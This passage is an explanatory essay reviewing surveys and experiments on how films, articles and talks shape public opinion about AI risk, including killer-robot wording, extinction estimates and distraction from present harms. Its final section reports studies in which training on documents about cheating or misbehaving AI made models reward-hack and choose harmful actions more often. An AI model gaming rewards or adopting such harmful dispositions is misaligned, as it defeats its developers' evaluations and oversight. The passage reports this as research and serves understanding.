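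The political scientist Charli Carpenter tested this accusation in 2013 and described the results on the blog Duck of Minerva. She used YouGov to ask 1,000 Americans how they felt about letting machines choose targets. Half read about "robotic weapons" in dry military language, and the other half about "lethal robots". She then asked about a campaign to ban the weapons, calling them "fully autonomous weapons" for one half of the sample and "killer robots" for the other.

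The wording made almost no difference. Nearly 40% were strongly opposed to the weapons under either description, and a majority supported a ban whatever the campaign was called. The small difference that Carpenter did find was within the margin of error, which for two groups of 500 is about

1.96 × √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 500) ≈ 0.06, or 6 percentage points.

The test therefore makes a large effect unlikely, but the phrase could still have changed the minds of two or three people in every hundred.

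Carpenter and Kevin Young also looked at the films themselves, in work they summarize on the politics site Good Authority. A representative sample of 1,000 Americans marked which films and series they had seen from a list of popular ones, several of them about killer robots. Half did this before answering questions about autonomous weapons, so that they would have the films in mind, and the other half did it afterwards.

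Reminding people of the films had no significant effect on the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more opposed still if they had just gone through the list. The link between viewing and opposition is another correlation, with the problems that involves. The effect of the list is better evidence, because chance decided who saw it first. It suggests that films affect what devoted fans say about weapons, at least when they have just been reminded of them. However, devoted fans were a small part of the sample, and a difference in a small group is more likely to be a fluke.

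Young and Carpenter also let people explain their opposition in their own words. Few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or practical reasons for not letting a machine decide whom to kill. People don't always know where their fears come from, but these reasons are good enough on their own. Carpenter concluded that people fear killer robots because the weapons themselves are scary, whatever they are called.

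Both results are about weapons, which would be frightening even if nobody had ever made a film about them. Films might matter more for an idea like superintelligence, which most people have no other way to picture. Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning people to watch *The Terminator* or a comedy, then surveying them a few weeks later. But this would measure the effect of only one more film, since most participants would have grown up with such stories.

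### What articles and talks can do

Non-fiction can change people's views of AI within an hour. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans online between January and May 2026 and questioned them before and after they read about AI. One group, with 97 people in the final analysis, got a "doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. One excerpt included a warning that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons.

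Hou and colleagues report the strength of their evidence as a *Bayes factor*, which is how many times more likely the results are if reading changed people's views than if it didn't. Opinion on whether AI is good or bad for society moved towards bad, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000. That is overwhelming evidence that people changed their answers, though the change may have been small. People also lost some confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of 37.

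Readers' views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed. The results were seven times more likely if reading the articles had no effect on these views than if it had one. Fear of catastrophe and fear for jobs thus seem separate enough that an article can raise one without the other. The results were inconclusive on whether reading changed views about people losing control of AI, which is surprising given what the articles were about.

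One reason may be that the questions on control differed before and after the reading. The questions on safety testing also changed, so some of the lost confidence might come from the new wording. The question about society stayed the same, so its result is the most trustworthy. But the test had no comparison group of its own, and some readers may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

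In the main part of the experiment, another 718 people read neutral explanations of AI, written either in human terms (nobody fully understands "how they think") or in mechanical ones (nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them"). The wording made little or no difference to their views, which agrees with Carpenter's result on "killer robots". In both experiments, people seem to have responded much more to a text's content than to its wording.

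At the Harvard event in March 2026, Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes on why superintelligence could kill everyone, then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and took questions from the audience. Of about 180 people, 89 answered the same questions before and after. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because people chose from broad bands such as 40–60% and 60–80%.

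Most people didn't change their estimate. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised it. The effect was largest among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine of whom raised their estimate and none of whom lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and the other eight kept theirs.

The study had no control group of similar people who did not attend, and some people in this self-selected audience may have agreed with the speaker, who co-wrote the study, out of politeness. Still, the pattern makes sense, because an argument has more effect on someone hearing it for the first time.

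These studies don't show that non-fiction influences people more than films do. Hou and colleagues and the Harvard survey measured opinions within minutes of a reading or a talk, when any effect should be strongest, while Young and Carpenter only reminded people of films they might have seen years earlier. None of the studies measured whether a change of mind lasted even a week.

### Do films make the danger look silly?

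Fiction could also affect how seriously people take a danger, whether or not the stories frighten them. The journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast in March 2021 that science fiction had "sort of damaged" work on AI risk. She thought that when people hear the phrase "AI risk", they imagine robots that loathe humanity and a time traveller who has to stop them, and decide the whole idea is ridiculous.

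The best evidence on how fiction affects public views of AI comes from *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026), a study based on interviews with 60 university students in Budapest, none of them studying science or technology. Half were interviewed in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, and half in 2024 and 2025. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without being asked. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Eight said science fiction hadn't influenced them, but seven of those eight mentioned it anyway.

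Only two people thought science fiction was highly realistic, while six thought it was entirely unrealistic. Most thought it exaggerated something true. They often placed the worst outcomes 100 or 200 years away, which may be why a vivid film can make a danger feel less urgent. A few reacted against the films' negativity by becoming more positive about AI. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns because they sound like a film plot.

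That is plausible, but the interviews can't show how often it happens or what these students would have thought if nobody had made such films. The idea that machines might take over could sound just as ridiculous, perhaps more so, to someone who had never met it in fiction.

### Do films help people understand it?

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who goes by skluug thinks researchers should stop denying that their argument about AI risk resembles *The Terminator*. In both, people build a machine that is more powerful than they are and doesn't share their goals. Skluug argues that telling people the danger is nothing like the film, and then describing machines that exterminate humanity, will only confuse them. Skluug also thinks it is dishonest to deny a true comparison because it sounds silly.

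Skluug's best example of useful fiction, which comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, is a pair of 1998 films about objects from space threatening Earth, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*. They came out around the time that American politicians began to support the search for dangerous asteroids. The films may have helped build that support, but so may the comet that astronomers watched hit Jupiter in 1994. Asteroids are also an easier subject for a film than AI. Viewers can understand the danger by watching a rock hit the ground, whereas a film about AI has to explain why the machine would do any harm.

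The interviews in Budapest give skluug some support. About a third of the students used a film as shorthand. One described a bad future as "Like the Matrix!" and expected the interviewer to understand. Another used *WALL-E*, an animated film in which machines do everything for people, to explain a fear that "we won't be useful anymore". That fear is close to the question of whether people would still be needed, and it doesn't involve a war with robots. But people who use a film as shorthand also pick up its mistakes. Someone who thinks of *The Terminator* may watch for an army of robots and pay little attention to software with too many permissions.

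Films helped the students much less to imagine a good future. They could describe burning cities and human resistance in detail, but their good futures were mostly a little more convenient than the present, with robots to cook and wash the dishes. More than half said that the bad future was easier to imagine. Vicsek and Pinter call this an "imagination gap" and worry that people who can't picture a good future will find it hard to demand one. The gap may also put Musk's age of plenty at a disadvantage in public debate, whatever its merits. Hollywood may not be the only cause, since a happy society with no serious problems makes a dull story in any medium.

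The students interviewed in 2024 and 2025 relied less on films and more on their own experience with tools like ChatGPT. They also talked more about misinformation, jobs and unfair decisions. These differences are what one would expect as AI becomes an ordinary part of life, but the two groups were different people, so the interviews don't prove that anyone changed their mind.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

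Critics such as O'Sullivan complain that warnings about superintelligence draw attention away from the harm AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*. In three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people, they showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. They then asked participants how concerned they were about various dangers.

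The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias, which worried them much more from the start. This is the strongest of the studies on the effects of such stories, because it is large and the researchers assigned the headlines at random.

Vicsek and Pinter reach a less reassuring conclusion. The students they interviewed talked a lot about distant machine uprisings and rather little about problems such as biased algorithms, especially before ChatGPT. But the interviewers had asked about life 50 to 100 years from now, which invited answers about the distant future.

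Neither study provides much evidence about politicians and editors. A survey respondent can mark "very concerned" for both bias and extinction, but a parliament has limited time and must choose which bills to debate. Talk of extinction could still crowd out discussion of other harms there, even if the public can keep both in mind.

### Stories in the training data

AI models learn from huge collections of text, which include film plots, science fiction and essays about machines turning on their makers. Some researchers worry that a model may learn from these how an AI is expected to behave. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Nathan Hu and colleagues trained models on invented documents claiming that Claude tends to cheat to get high scores. The documents contained no examples of how to cheat, yet the models went on to cheat more often, though standard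 further training removed the worst of this behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained fairly small models from scratch with different amounts of text about good and bad AI. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models choose harmful actions more often in test questions. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of such choices from 45% to 9%, and part of the difference survived later training. Most of the extra documents were written for the study, so the results don't show how much *The Terminator* influences a model like Claude or GPT-6. They do suggest that developers could reduce any such influence by adding examples of well-behaved AI, without removing every story about a hostile machine.
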